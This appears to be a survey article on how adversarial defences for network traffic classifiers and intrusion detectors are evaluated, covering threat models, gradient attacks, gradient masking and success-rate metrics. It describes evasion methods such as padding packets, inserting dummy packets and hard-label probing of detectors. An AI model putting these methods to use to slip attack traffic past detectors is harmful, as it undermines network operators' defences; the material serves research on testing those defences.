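# White-box and black-box evaluation of adversarial defences for network traffic classifiers

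## Traffic classifiers, evasion and the parts of a threat model

A network traffic classifier is a machine-learning model that labels packets or flows. A flow is the set of packets that two endpoints exchange in one connection. The label may identify an application (a video call, a game), a service such as a VPN, or whether the traffic belongs to an attack. Classifiers that detect attacks are called intrusion detectors. Network operators use traffic classifiers to block attacks, choose routes and balance load. Many classifiers ignore the contents of packets and use their sizes and delays, which stay visible when the sender encrypts the contents.

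Whoever sends network traffic can alter it to make a classifier mislabel it. Altering an input in this way while the model is in use is called evasion. Researchers have proposed many defences, and they usually test a defence by attacking it themselves. In a white-box test, the attacker knows the model's architecture and weights. In a black-box test, the attacker doesn't know the model's internals but may know or observe other things. The result depends heavily on what the attacker is allowed to know, so a defended classifier can look robust in one test and weak in the other.

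### From packets to a decision

Jin and Apostolaki (2024), in *Robustifying ML-powered Network Classifiers with PANTS*, describe a traffic classifier as two functions applied in order. A flow p is a sequence of packets, each with a size, direction and arrival time. A feature-extraction function φ turns the flow into a list of numbers, and a model f turns those numbers into a label, so the full classifier computes f(φ(p)).

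In one common design, the feature extractor φ computes statistics over a whole flow (the packets of one connection), such as the longest gap between packets, and passes them to a random forest (many decision trees that vote) or a small neural network. In another, φ lists the size, direction and delay of each packet in order, and a larger neural network reads the list. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (elShehaby and Matrawy, 2026) uses the statistical design in its experiments, turning each flow into up to 123 numbers and rescaling the numerical features to a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one. The model then outputs a label, which can determine how the traffic is handled. In *A Hard-Label Black-Box Evasion Attack against ML-based Malicious Traffic Detection Systems* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), the detector sits on the link into the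 victim's network, forwards traffic it labels benign, and drops or slows the rest.

The attacker in this example wants the label "benign", but people evade traffic classifiers for other reasons too. Jin and Apostolaki describe an operator who sends real-time applications such as online games over a fast path with little bandwidth. An application developer could adjust packet sizes and delays so that an ordinary program passes for a game and gets the better path. A compromised router could alter other people's traffic in the same way and congest the fast path until the real games stall. Where a censor runs the classifier, the person evading it may be a user trying to reach a blocked service.

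### What a threat model has to state

A threat model specifies the attacker's goal, what they know, what feedback they get and how they can change traffic. Papers often reduce all four to a single word, such as "white-box" or "black-box", and this causes much of the confusion about threat models.

When a detector has only two labels, the attacker's goal is simple, since only one kind of mistake helps the intruder. With more labels, the attacker can seek any wrong label (an untargeted attack) or a chosen one (a targeted attack). The developer in the routing example needs a targeted attack, because there is no gain if the operator mistakes the application for a file transfer. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, point out that targeted attacks are harder to carry out, so a defender who wants to argue robustness should test against untargeted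 attacks.

On knowledge, Athalye and colleagues complain that earlier work overloaded the words white-box, grey-box, black-box and no-box, and they decline to define them yet again. They list instead what a defender might reveal or keep secret:

- the model's architecture and its weights;
- the training algorithm and the training data;
- any randomness at test time, either the values drawn or only their distribution;
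- where the weights are secret, whether the attacker may query the model, and whether a query returns numerical scores or only the top label.

They were writing about image classifiers, which take pixels as input, and their list has no entry for features. A list for traffic classifiers needs one, because an attacker who does not know φ does not know which properties of a flow the classifier uses. NIST (2025), the US standards agency's taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, places knowledge of the feature representation among the grey-box assumptions and names cybersecurity as a field where this assumption matters. Its draft successor, NIST (2026), concentrates on AI agents but still sorts attacks by the attacker's goals, objectives, capabilities and knowledge.

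An attacker may also know or not know about the defence. One who has the model's weights but does not know that a filter cleans the inputs first is much weaker than one who knows about both. An adaptive attack is one that the tester chooses or retrains to take account of the defence. Athalye and colleagues include knowledge of the defence in their white-box setting and hold that anyone proposing a defence must attempt an adaptive attack on it.

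Even "white-box" is defined in different ways. Under NIST's general definition, a white-box attacker has the training data as well as the architecture, and an attacker who has the model and its parameters but not the training data is grey-box. Athalye and colleagues would call the latter attacker white-box. In what follows, white-box means knowledge of the architecture and weights, and so of gradients where the model has any.

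Feedback is what the target returns during the attack, which may be nothing, a decision or a numerical score. This part of the threat model also covers how many queries the attacker can make. Athalye and colleagues object to threat models that cap the attacker's computing power, arguing that a defence that takes ten seconds to break is no more robust than one that takes a second. A cap on queries is easier to justify, because each query has to pass through the defender's system. For intrusion detection, Vitorino, Praça and Maia (2023), in *SoK*, a review of 98 publications, assume very little feedback: the attacker learns that an altered flow evaded detection only if the whole cyber-attack succeeds. Liu and colleagues allow somewhat more, since their attacker sends probes and infers from the replies whether the detector blocked them.

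How an attacker can change traffic depends on their position in the network. A program at one end of the connection controls the size and timing of the packets it sends. A router along the way can delay packets but cannot rewrite an encrypted packet without detection. The threat model must also define how large a change can be and what the altered traffic must still do.

### Where the named attacks fall

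The usual names for attacks mix these axes. Some describe knowledge, some describe feedback, and "transfer" describes a method.

| Attack | Knowledge of the target | Feedback from the target | How the attacker finds the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| White-box | Architecture and weights, often the defence too | None needed; the attacker can run a copy | Usually follows the model's gradients |
| Grey-box | Part of the system, such as features or training data | Any kind, or none | Varies |
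| Transfer | Enough to train a surrogate, a stand-in model | None in some versions; queries in others | Attacks the surrogate, then tries the result on the target |
| Score-based | No internals | Numerical output | Tracks how the score moves as the input changes |
| Hard-label | No internals | Decision only | Searches using passes and blocks |

A single attack can belong in several rows. A transfer attack whose surrogate was trained on the target's training data is also a grey-box attack. A score-based attack may or may not assume that the attacker knows the features, and the name doesn't indicate which.

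"Black-box" is the label researchers apply least consistently. When Vitorino and colleagues sorted attack methods that researchers had used against intrusion detectors, they moved some self-described black-box methods to grey-box because those methods need the feature set to decide what to alter. Of the twelve methods they left under black-box, only six need the model to output confidence scores. The label can also change with the target. Liu and colleagues compare their method with an older one, Traffic Manipulator, which they run with the feature extractor of a detector called Kitsune. They class Traffic Manipulator as grey-box against Kitsune and black-box against the five other detectors, though the method is the same throughout.

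The setting Liu and colleagues use is among the strictest in the literature. The attacker has no access to the model, parameters, feature extractor or training data, and receives only a pass or a block. But the attack is designed for detectors that rely on statistical patterns such as sizes and delays, and the attacker is given public recordings of benign traffic to imitate. These assumptions are reasonable, but the term "black-box" does not convey them. Two black-box results are comparable only if the papers make the same assumptions about features, data, type of output and number of queries.

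### Gradient attacks and perturbation budgets

White-box tests of neural networks mostly use two algorithms from image research. Both start from the loss J, a number that grows as the model's output moves away from the true label y. The gradient of J with respect to the input x shows whether a small increase or decrease in each feature would increase J.

The Fast Gradient Sign Method (FGSM) takes one step:

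$$x_{adv} = x + \epsilon \cdot \text{sign}(\nabla_x J(\theta, x, y))$$

Here θ stands for the model's weights. The sign function keeps only the direction of each gradient entry, so every feature with a non-zero gradient moves up or down by exactly ε. If a detector computed a weighted sum of its features, with weights w₁ to w_d, one FGSM step would lower the score of a malicious flow by ε(|w₁| + … + |w_d|), which can be large even when ε is small because the changes add up across features.

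Projected Gradient Descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps of size α and recomputes the gradient after each one:

$$x_{t+1} = \Pi_{x+S}\left(x_t + \alpha \cdot \text{sign}(\nabla_x J(\theta, x_t, y))\right)$$

S is the set of allowed changes. If a step leaves the allowed region around the original x, the projection Π moves the point back inside. Jin and Apostolaki start the sequence at x, while elShehaby and Matrawy start PGD at a random point within the region and call the version without the random start the Basic Iterative Method. The name PGD can therefore refer to slightly different attacks. Neither algorithm applies directly to a random forest, because its output changes in jumps and has no useful gradient.

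The region S is the perturbation budget. If δ is the change to an input with d features, its L-infinity size is its largest absolute entry, max|δᵢ|, and its L2 size is its Euclidean length, √(δ₁² + … + δ_d²). An L-infinity budget of ε lets every feature change by up to ε at once. If every feature changes by the full ε, the L2 size is √(d·ε²) = ε√d.

When papers compare models with different numbers of features, the same ε allows larger L2 changes to the inputs with more features. With ε = 0.1, the largest possible change has L2 length 0.55 for a 30-feature input and 1.11 for a 123-feature input. When elShehaby and Matrawy attack narrow and wide models at equal ε, they treat the larger L2 changes allowed on the wide model as a real disadvantage of having more features. That is fair, but part of the gap between the models comes from the choice of budget. L2 figures also need checking for how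 they were calculated, as Athalye and colleagues divide theirs by the number of pixels.

A budget is easy to interpret for images. An ε of 0.031 allows every pixel's brightness to change by 8 steps out of 256, which people can hardly see. elShehaby and Matrawy rescale their traffic features, so an ε of 0.5 is half a standard deviation of each feature, which might be a few bytes for one and several seconds for another. Some of their features are categories coded as 0 or 1, and changing one of those by 0.5 doesn't correspond to any change in a packet.

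### Feature space and traffic space

FGSM and PGD, as written above, are feature-space attacks, which change the numbers that the model receives. A traffic-space attack changes packets, and φ then computes the features from them. Turning altered features back into packets is hard because φ usually has no inverse, and there may be no sequence of packets that produces those features.

Vitorino and colleagues give an example based on a denial-of-service attack that ties up a web server by holding connections open. The packets in their flow arrive between 20 and 30 seconds apart, and two of the flow's features are the minimum and maximum gap between packets. The server closes a connection after 30 seconds of silence. An attack in feature space might change the minimum to 18 seconds and the maximum to 32. Such a flow can exist, but it is harmless because the server closes the connection before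 the late packet arrives. The attack might instead produce a minimum of 26 and a maximum of 24, which is impossible in a real flow because the minimum can't exceed the maximum. A classifier may well label both inputs benign, and a test in feature space would then count both as successes.

Vitorino and colleagues draw two requirements from this case. An altered flow should be valid, meaning that it obeys the structure of network traffic, and coherent, meaning that it still does what flows of its class do. Jin and Apostolaki ask for much the same but give different examples. TCP, the protocol that carries most web traffic, never acknowledges a packet before the other side has sent it, and a voice call delayed until it resembles web browsing is no longer usable.

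Feature-space tests can exaggerate the danger because they admit impossible flows, but they can also understate it by leaving out flows that are easy to produce. A small change in traffic may be a large change in features. Jin and Apostolaki note that a single dummy packet, sent shortly after another, can push a flow well outside the region that a feature-level guarantee covers. A norm in feature space is therefore a poor measure of how hard a change is for the attacker to make.

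### Defences that recur

Adversarial training is the most widely studied defence. The developer generates adversarial inputs during training, gives them their correct labels, and trains the model on them. Athalye and colleagues state the version built on PGD as a problem with two layers:

$$\theta^* = \arg\min_{\theta} \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \left[ \max_{\delta \in [-\epsilon,\epsilon]^d} J(\theta, x+\delta, y) \right]$$

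The inner part searches for the worst change within the budget, and the outer part chooses the weights that perform best on average against such changes. Finding the true worst case is infeasible, so PGD approximates it, and the strength of that attack limits how robust the trained model can be. According to NIST, the method usually reduces accuracy somewhat on ordinary inputs. For traffic, Jin and Apostolaki found that training on flows that could never occur also reduces accuracy, without adding much robustness.

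Other developers leave the model unchanged and add a detector for altered inputs, which rejects suspicious flows before or after classification. Such detectors have a poor record, at least outside networking. NIST cites work that bypassed ten of them, and a later result that detecting adversarial inputs is as hard as classifying them correctly. Ensembles combine several models or defences, in the hope that a change that fools one will not fool the rest. Athalye and colleagues, citing earlier experiments, say that a combination of defences is usually not much stronger than its strongest member.

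A model's structure can also serve as a defence. elShehaby and Matrawy tested around 2,200 configurations and recommend a single hidden layer, about 30 features and ReLU units, which output zero for any negative input. They report that this model resisted gradient attacks better than deeper networks with adversarial training. They attribute ReLU's advantage to gradient masking, in which adversarial inputs exist but the model's gradients don't point to them. It is therefore unclear how well the model would resist an attack that doesn't use gradients.

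Randomised smoothing is a different kind of defence because it comes with a proof. The defender adds Gaussian noise to many copies of an input, classifies each copy, and returns the most common label. For some inputs, the defender can then give a proof, called a certificate, that no change below a certain L2 length would alter the answer. Against an L-infinity attacker, who can change each feature by up to ε, the √d relation means that a certified L2 radius of r covers every possible change only if ε is at most r/√d, which is about 0.09 for 123 features and a radius of 1.

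### What counts as a success

The attack success rate is the share of attempts that evade the classifier, but papers use different denominators to calculate it. For example, suppose a classifier detects 900 of 1,000 unaltered malicious flows. After the attacker alters the flows, 450 of those 900 evade detection, and the 100 that the classifier originally missed still do.

One can report that 50% of the flows detected before the attack then evaded detection (450 of 900), that the attack turned 45% of all flows from caught to missed (450 of 1,000), or that 55% of all flows went undetected (550 of 1,000). All three figures are correct, but the last includes 100 flows that the detector missed without any attack, so this measure would give a "success rate" of 10% even if nobody attacked the detector.

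All three counts appear in published work. Athalye and colleagues cite an image defence whose developers measured accuracy only on images that the model had first classified correctly, which corresponds to the 50% count. elShehaby and Matrawy define success as the proportion of adversarial examples that flip a correct prediction to a wrong one. Read literally, this definition divides by all adversarial examples and so gives the 45% count. Liu and colleagues use the fraction of malicious flows that the detector misses, which is the 55% count. The three are nearly equal for a detector that initially catches almost everything, but they can differ widely if the detector is weak or a defence has lowered its accuracy on ordinary traffic.

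The alarm threshold matters as much as the denominator. A detector that flagged every flow as malicious would show no successful evasion on any of the three counts, but it would be useless. One remedy is to fix the false-positive rate, the share of benign flows that the detector flags, at the same level for every defence under test. Liu and colleagues instead set each detector's threshold to maximise its F1 score, which balances missed attacks against false alarms, on validation data. This is sensible for tuning one detector, but two detectors tuned this way can have different false-positive rates, and the one that raises more alarms may look more robust for that reason alone.

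When a test uses several attacks, the reported evasion rate also depends on how their results are combined. Suppose two attacks each evade the classifier on 30% of flows, with no overlap. Reporting only the best single attack gives 30%, while counting a flow as lost if either attack succeeds gives 60%. Athalye and colleagues recommend the second method because a real attacker can use whichever attack works on each flow.

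## What theory says about giving the attacker more knowledge

An attacker who learns more about a classifier can always ignore the new information, so extra knowledge should never make an attack weaker. Yet in some published tests, black-box attacks fool a model that white-box attacks failed to fool. This can happen because the theory concerns the best attack open to each attacker, while an experiment runs particular algorithms that may fall short of it. Most of the evidence comes from image recognition.

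### The ordering argument

Djilani, Ghamizi and Cordy (2024), in *RobustBlack*, define robust accuracy as the share of inputs that a classifier labels correctly under every permitted change. The same idea works for any set of attacks A. Take n test flows, where flow xᵢ has the true label yᵢ and attack a turns it into a(xᵢ), within the budget. The robust accuracy of a classifier F against the whole set is

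$$R(A) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\min_{a \in A}\mathbf{1}[F(a(x_i)) = y_i]$$

The bracket is 1 for a correct label and 0 for a wrong one, so a flow adds to the score only if the classifier labels it correctly under every attack in A.

Now let B be the attacks open to a black-box attacker and W those open to a white-box attacker. Someone who has the model can run a private copy, answer their own queries and carry out any black-box attack on it. W therefore contains everything in B, and a minimum over a larger set can't be higher:

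$$B \subseteq W \;\Rightarrow\; R(W) \le R(B)$$

True white-box robustness can equal black-box robustness but cannot exceed it.

A black-box attacker may have training data that a white-box attacker lacks. Even so, an ideal white-box attacker would do at least as well, because it could use the weights to check every permitted change, and so would find any successful change that the training data could reveal.

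Two other conditions matter more for traffic. The white-box attacker needs the feature extractor as well as the model to run a copy of the classifier on packets. Both attackers also need the same goal and must be able to make the same changes to traffic. If one attacker uses gradients to shift feature values and the other inserts dummy packets by trial and error, neither set of attacks contains the other, and the ordering doesn't apply.

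### Why measured scores can break the order

Nobody can compute R(W) exactly for a realistic network, and Djilani and colleagues note that the problem is intractable in general. Testers instead run an attack and report the accuracy that remains, which is an upper bound on R(W). A weak attack gives a loose bound.

*Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* (Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues, 2018) defines a model's obscurity to an attack as the gap L − L̂, where L is the model's average loss under the worst permitted changes and L̂ is its average loss under the changes that the attack finds. Obscurity can't be negative, but it can be large for a gradient attack and small for a cruder one. The measured scores then come out in the wrong order, with the gradient attack appearing weaker than the cruder one.

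They showed this with SPSA, an attack that needs no gradients. It nudges the input in a random direction and in the opposite one, then uses the difference between the two outputs to choose its next step. Under SPSA, the accuracy of PixelDefend, an image defence, fell from the 75% reported in its original evaluation to below 10%, and the accuracy of another defence, a denoiser, fell from 75% to zero. A model with adversarial training stayed close to its original 47%.

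A detector with one feature can reproduce the effect. Suppose it flags any flow whose mean gap between packets is below 0.35. A malicious flow has a mean gap of 0.30, and the budget lets the attacker change it by up to 0.10. The detector's output is flat on both sides of the threshold, so the gradient at 0.30 is zero. Each step of PGD therefore adds α · sign(0), which is zero. After a thousand steps the flow is still at 0.30, and the tester records the detector as robust.

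A hard-label attacker who tries 0.40 gets through. An attacker who draws values at random from the permitted range, 0.20 to 0.40, can also get through, because a quarter of that range lies at or above the threshold. Ten draws succeed with probability 1 − 0.75¹⁰, or about 94%. A white-box attacker could read off the threshold and choose 0.40, so the detector's true robustness on this flow is zero for both kinds of attacker. PGD failed because it uses white-box knowledge in only one way. If the tester counts the random search as part of the white-box test, the measured white-box robustness is no longer higher than the black-box robustness.

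### Three forms of gradient masking

The toy detector is an example of gradient masking. Athalye and colleagues studied defences whose design causes gradient masking. They described three forms of it and a way to bypass each.

Shattered gradients are missing or wrong because the defence contains a step such as rounding or because its arithmetic is numerically unstable. The attacker can get past them by running the real model forwards but substituting a smooth approximation when computing the gradient. In the toy case, replacing the jump at 0.35 with a gentle slope would give PGD a direction to follow, and it would reach 0.40. elShehaby and Matrawy describe the zero derivative of ReLU units as shattering the gradient in their intrusion detectors.

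Stochastic gradients come from defences that add randomness when the model is in use. The gradient from one random draw may point in almost any direction, so the attacker averages the gradients from many draws, a method called expectation over transformation (EOT).

Exploding or vanishing gradients arise when a defence feeds its output back through a neural network many times, making the computation so deep that the gradient becomes useless. The attacker searches over other variables instead, so that the gradient no longer has to pass through the loop.

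Athalye and colleagues applied these methods to nine defences from a 2018 machine-learning conference, all published with claims of white-box robustness. Seven relied on masked gradients. The attacks defeated six of those completely and one partially, while staying within the limits set in each defence's paper. The other two defences used adversarial training.

### The warning signs, and a defence that showed none

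The same paper lists five signs that a gradient attack is failing for the wrong reason:

- A one-step attack does better than an iterative one, which suggests that the iterative attack is stuck.
- Black-box attacks do better than white-box attacks.
- An attack with no limit on the size of the change still fails on some inputs.
- Random sampling finds adversarial inputs where the gradient attack finds none.
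- A larger budget doesn't raise the success rate.

PGD on the toy detector shows the last four. It misses the first only because the one-step attack doesn't move either.

Researchers soon began to treat the list as a test that a defence could pass by showing none of the five signs. In *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) gave a counterexample, Parametric Noise Injection, which adds random noise to a network's weights or internal values and learns during training how much to add. Its developers had reported that it showed none of the signs.

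Popovic and colleagues adversarially trained image networks with and without random noise. Under PGD with a budget of 4/255 per pixel, the network without noise kept 50.9% accuracy and one noisy version kept 60.6%. When the attacker averaged each gradient over 25 draws of the noise, the noisy version's accuracy fell to 44.5%, about six points below that of the network without noise. Averaged PGD left every noisy version they tested less accurate than the network without noise.

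The noise had weakened PGD without stopping it, which may be why the checklist results looked normal. PGD still beat the one-step attack on the noisy network, cutting accuracy to 60.6%, compared with 71.2% for the one-step attack. Popovic and colleagues took the clean checklist result from the defence's original paper and did not repeat it on their own networks. Still, the case shows that a defence can pass the checklist while masking its gradients. Popovic and colleagues recommend adding averaged gradients to the checks, but warn that even this won't catch every case.

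### Nine image defences against adaptive black-box attacks

*Beware the Black-Box* (Mahmood, van Dijk and Gurevin, 2020) tests nine defences against black-box attacks. Most of these defences had previously been tested against white-box attacks, but only weakly or not at all against black-box ones. The attacker holds some of the training images, asks the defended model to label them, and trains a surrogate on those labels, so the surrogate learns to imitate the defence as well as perform the task. The attacker then runs six standard white-box methods on the surrogate and submits the resulting adversarial examples to the defended model.

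Each defence's score was the accuracy it added over an undefended network facing the same attack. When the attacker had all the training data, seven of the nine defences added less than 25 percentage points on each of two image datasets. The two exceptions were not the same on both datasets, and only Buffer Zones exceeded 25 points on both. It rejects an input unless several differently prepared networks give it the same label. Its strongest version lost about 17 points of accuracy on unattacked inputs on one dataset and 16 on the other.

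A defence that is truly robust to white-box attacks is also robust to black-box attacks, just as security against a stronger adversary in cryptology covers weaker ones. Mahmood and colleagues conclude that white-box robustness doesn't automatically bring black-box robustness, but this applies only to good scores against white-box attacks that were too weak. Their nine defences fit this reading, since an earlier study with adaptive white-box attacks had already found weaknesses in four of them.

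Robustness to strong white-box attacks does seem to carry over to black-box attacks. Djilani and colleagues ran 13 black-box attacks against models for ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. The models that had been hardened against AutoAttack, a standard bundle of strong attacks, also resisted the black-box attacks. One of the best transfer attacks succeeded 87.4% of the time against an ordinary model, but only 2.2% of the time against an adversarially trained model from 2020.

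### What newer evaluations add

In *AutoAdvExBench* (2025), Carlini, Rando and colleagues count more than thirty peer-reviewed image defences that later analysis showed to be ineffective. They add that searches without gradients can often break a defence, though white-box attacks often do better.

Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, re-examined a defence that combines predictions from several layers of a network, made on noisy copies of the image at different resolutions. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour images, the defence kept 61.8% accuracy under AutoAttack and 54.0% under plain PGD with 500 steps. They then computed the attack on a copy of the model that replaced the defence's unusual rule for combining predictions with a simple average, and tested the resulting images on the real model. This transfer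 attack reduced accuracy to 32.6%, and averaging gradients and further tuning reduced it to about 11%. When a transfer attack beats a direct one, it is a classic warning sign that the direct attack is too weak. The transfer attack here still depended on white-box knowledge, because only someone who knew the defence in detail could have built the copy.

Masking can also occur in undefended networks. In *Busting the Paper Ballot*, Mahmood, Verma and colleagues (2025) trained ordinary networks to tell filled from empty bubbles on ballots. Their outputs became so extreme that rounding erased the gradient. For one image, the raw outputs for the two classes were about 49.2 and −48.6. The second class therefore had a probability of roughly 10⁻⁴³, which the computer rounded to zero. The gradient of the standard loss depends on the difference between the predicted and true probabilities, here (1,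 0) − (1, 0), so it was exactly zero.

They kept the attack and the white-box access the same and changed only the loss, using the gap between the raw outputs instead of the probabilities. When every pixel could take any value, one network's accuracy fell from 100% to 0%. A working attack could not have left it at 100%. But at a budget of 8/255, that network kept 100% under both losses, while the same architecture trained on a harder dataset fell from 30.4% to 0%. So a warning sign makes a score untrustworthy but doesn't show that the true score is low. Intrusion detectors are often two-class models with near-perfect accuracy on their test data, and they could plausibly have the same rounding problem.

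Some scores are inflated for reasons unrelated to gradients. *Dummy-Aware Weighted Attack (DAWA)* (2026) concerns defences that add a dummy class to the model's outputs. A standard attack pushes the input towards the easiest wrong class, which the defence arranges to be the dummy, so the attack meets its objective without harming the defender. Software faults can also inflate scores. *AttackBench* (2024) compared more than 100 implementations of gradient attacks and found that very few beat the rest and that coding problems weakened many of them. Other bugs make a defence look weaker than it is. Zhang and colleagues corrected the first version of their report because a bug had allowed changes ten times larger than the budget.

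Researchers have since developed better checks, including a way to test whether an evaluation would notice adversarial inputs if they existed, a question Uesato and colleagues had suggested asking. The tester retrains a model's last layer so that every input is certain to have an adversarial neighbour, then runs the original attack. When Zhang and colleagues did this with the ensemble defence's evaluation code, the attack passed this test only 60% of the time. *Keep It Real* (2025), a study of defences that compress images, replaced the gradient with random noise. The attack did about as well as before, so the real gradient had been contributing little. *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* (2026) goes beyond white-box access by building probes, called canaries, into training. The audit exposed weaknesses that standard evaluations had missed.

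Papers still use the reasoning that Popovic and colleagues criticised. *Efficient Adversarial Malware Defense via Trust-Based Raw Override and Confidence-Adaptive Bit-Depth Reduction* (2025) reports similar success rates for gradient and black-box attacks, and treats the agreement as a sign of genuine robustness. But a defence can hinder both kinds of attack at once, as random noise does when the attacker fails to average it out. *Fluently Lying* (2026), which tests an object detector, argues against masking partly on the grounds that transfer attacks did worse than white-box ones. Theory predicts that order, but a partly masked model can show it too. The study also supports its case with other checks, but leaves query attacks for later work.

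Gradient masking can also target black-box attackers. *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* (2026) describes a defence that distorts the gradient information an attacker can infer from numerical scores. In the tests, the defence made the score-based attacks less successful without reducing ordinary accuracy. Because resisting an attacker with less knowledge does not imply resisting one with more, this result gives no assurance against someone who has the weights.

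### When it helps to hide the defence

If knowledge can only help the attacker, a defender might gain by withholding information. In *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning*, Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum (2026) used nine transfer attacks and 181 models to measure the gain from hiding only whether an image classifier has a defence. The attacker can't query the target and must choose between a defended and an undefended surrogate.

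Attacks usually worked better when the surrogate and target were either both defended or both undefended. On CIFAR-10, the nine attacks caused an average error rate of 77% when both models were undefended. Against defended targets, the average was 15% with an undefended surrogate and about 21% with a defended one.

Fenaux and colleagues then treated the choice as a game with two versions, one in which both sides choose in secret and one in which the attacker knows the defender's choice. The error rates below are for the target on ImageNet under one attack, VNI-FGSM, and include the mistakes the models make without any attack.

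| Attacker's surrogate | Target undefended | Target defended |
|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 58.16% | 30.01% |
| Defended | 34.84% | 36.41% |

If the defender announces that it uses a defended model, the attacker uses a defended surrogate and the error rate is 36.41%. If the defender keeps its choice secret, its best strategy is to deploy the undefended model 21.5% of the time, and the attacker's best reply is to use a defended surrogate about 95% of the time. The expected error is then 36.07%, so secrecy lowers it by 0.34 percentage points. By the usual theory of such games, the defender could publish the 21.5% figure and lose nothing, provided the attacker can't tell which model is running.

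On CIFAR-10, hiding the choice of model did not help against the same attack, because the defended model was the better choice whatever the attacker did, and an attacker could work that out unaided. Hiding the choice helped in 11 of the 18 combinations of attack and dataset, by at most 1.04 points. When the attacker could also pick the best of the nine attacks, the benefit was 0.18 points on ImageNet and zero on CIFAR-10.

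Keeping a model secret protects it far more when the attacker uses a surrogate unlike it. On CIFAR-10, the best attack with an undefended surrogate added 4.6 points of error to defended models, while the best with a defended surrogate added 17.2. Many earlier benchmarks used only undefended surrogates, which made defended models look safer than they were.

Fenaux and colleagues did not test whether hiding which defence is in place helps, though they suspect that mixing several defences would help more. Such details can matter a great deal to a white-box attacker, since Zhang and colleagues made their largest gain by replacing one known component. In the game, the attacker also gets only one attempt. An attacker who can send many flows and watch which get through might discover whether a traffic classifier has a defence.

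## Gradient-based tests of neural intrusion detectors

In the usual white-box test of a neural intrusion detector, the attacker has the model's weights and runs FGSM, PGD or a similar algorithm. The test measures how often that one algorithm, with one set of settings, finds a change within the perturbation budget that flips the predicted label.

Researchers have two good reasons to start with gradient-based tests. First, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) argue in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* that a defender can't expect to keep an algorithm secret, so a test should assume that the attacker knows how the defence works. Second, random testing misses rare failures. If a model fails on one input in a billion, a million random trials have just under a 0.1% chance of revealing it. An early study in intrusion detection, *Adversarial Training for Deep Learning-based Intrusion Detection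 Systems* (2021), tested adversarial training against FGSM, BIM (the Basic Iterative Method) and PGD, and newer studies still follow that plan.

A gradient attack gives only a lower bound on a detector's vulnerability, because another method may succeed on flows where it failed. *Categorical Robustness Assessment for Machine Learning based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2026) instead describes its white-box FGSM test as an upper bound and adds that models which pass "will necessarily resist weaker black-box variants". elShehaby and Matrawy similarly write that gradient attacks calculate the optimal path across the decision boundary. That holds for a detector that computes a weighted sum, because its gradient is the same everywhere, but in a network with hidden layers the gradient gives only the slope at the current point.

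### Gradients turned into packets

*Adversarial Network Traffic* (Sadeghzadeh, Shiravi and Jalili, 2020), an early study, used gradients to compute changes that a sender could make to live traffic. It attacked six classifiers that sort traffic into chat, email, file transfer, streaming, torrents and voice calls. All six were convolutional networks, which slide small filters along a sequence, but their inputs differed. The attacker knew the input type, architecture, weights and outputs.

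Sadeghzadeh and colleagues computed one perturbation for each traffic class from recorded examples, because the attacker did not know how a new flow would continue. A chat, for example, depends on what two people type. They added the perturbation to new traffic as padding or dummy packets, which left the original content intact. The table gives recall, the share of a class that the classifier still labels correctly.

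| Classifier's input | Accuracy before attack | Added traffic | Recall under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| One packet, header and payload | 88.1% | Padding, 10% of packet size | Below 25% in every class |
| One packet, payload only | 66.7% | Padding, 30% of packet size | Below 3% in every class |
| First ten packets, headers and payloads | 81.5% | One dummy packet, 500 bytes | Below 4% in every class |
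| First ten packets, payloads only | 80.6% | One dummy packet, up to 1,400 bytes | About 0% in every class |
| Sizes of the first 100 packets | 76.2% | Five dummy packets | Below 12% for chat, email and torrents |
| Gaps between the first 100 packets | 76.5% | Seven dummy packets | Below 17% for chat, torrents and voice calls |

The study also ran each attack with random values in place of computed ones. Against the classifier that read packet sizes, random dummy packets were very effective on chat, email and torrents. Against the one that read gaps, they came close to the gradient attack in most classes. Much of the damage therefore required no knowledge of the weights, and without the random control it would have been attributed to the gradients.

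A gradient attack can fall short of the worst case. In tests by Sadeghzadeh and colleagues, recall for streaming fell as the attacker added up to seven dummy packets with chosen gaps, then rose as more were added. They suspect that the longer bursts began to look like streaming. An attacker who may add ten packets can stop at seven, so the higher recall at ten overstates the classifier's robustness.

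None of the six classifiers had a defence. The same perturbations did less damage to networks of another design, but the damage was still large. The accuracy of one such network, which read ten packets with their headers, fell from 77.4% to 42.9%.

### Input format and input size

In *Adversarial Robustness of Traffic Classification under Resource Constraints*, Chehade, Ragusa and colleagues (2025) tested whether the input format affects white-box robustness. They trained two convolutional networks, both small enough for cheap edge devices, to recognise ten ordinary applications and ten malware families. One network takes the first 784 bytes of a flow as a single string, and the other takes ten packets of 1,000 bytes each, arranged as a grid. Both scale each byte to between 0 and 1, so a budget of ε = 0.1 allows a byte's value to change by up to about 25 out of 255.

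| Accuracy | Flat string, 784 values | Packet grid, 10,000 values |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 99.60% | 99.18% |
| FGSM, ε = 0.1 | 86.49% | 32.23% |
| PGD, ε = 0.1 | 74.78% | 23.01% |
| After adversarial training: no attack | 98.98% | 98.71% |
| After adversarial training: FGSM, ε = 0.1 | 96.84% | 88.08% |
| After adversarial training: PGD, ε = 0.1 | 93.20% | 84.37% |

The grid looks far more fragile than the string, but it has almost thirteen times as many values, which Chehade and colleagues say is the likely cause. At ε = 0.1, the largest possible change has an L2 length of 0.1 × √784 = 2.8 for the string and 0.1 × √10,000 = 10 for the grid.

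Their results at smaller budgets allow a rough correction. At ε = 0.03 the grid's L2 limit is 3.0, close to the string's limit at ε = 0.1. With these limits, the grid keeps 34.60% under PGD and the string keeps 74.78%. After adversarial training the string no longer leads, with 93.20% against the grid's 96.65%. The correction isn't exact, because the attack did not change header bytes and the networks have different layers. The grid network had also trained on larger changes than those compared here. The ranking after adversarial training therefore depends on how one measures the budget.

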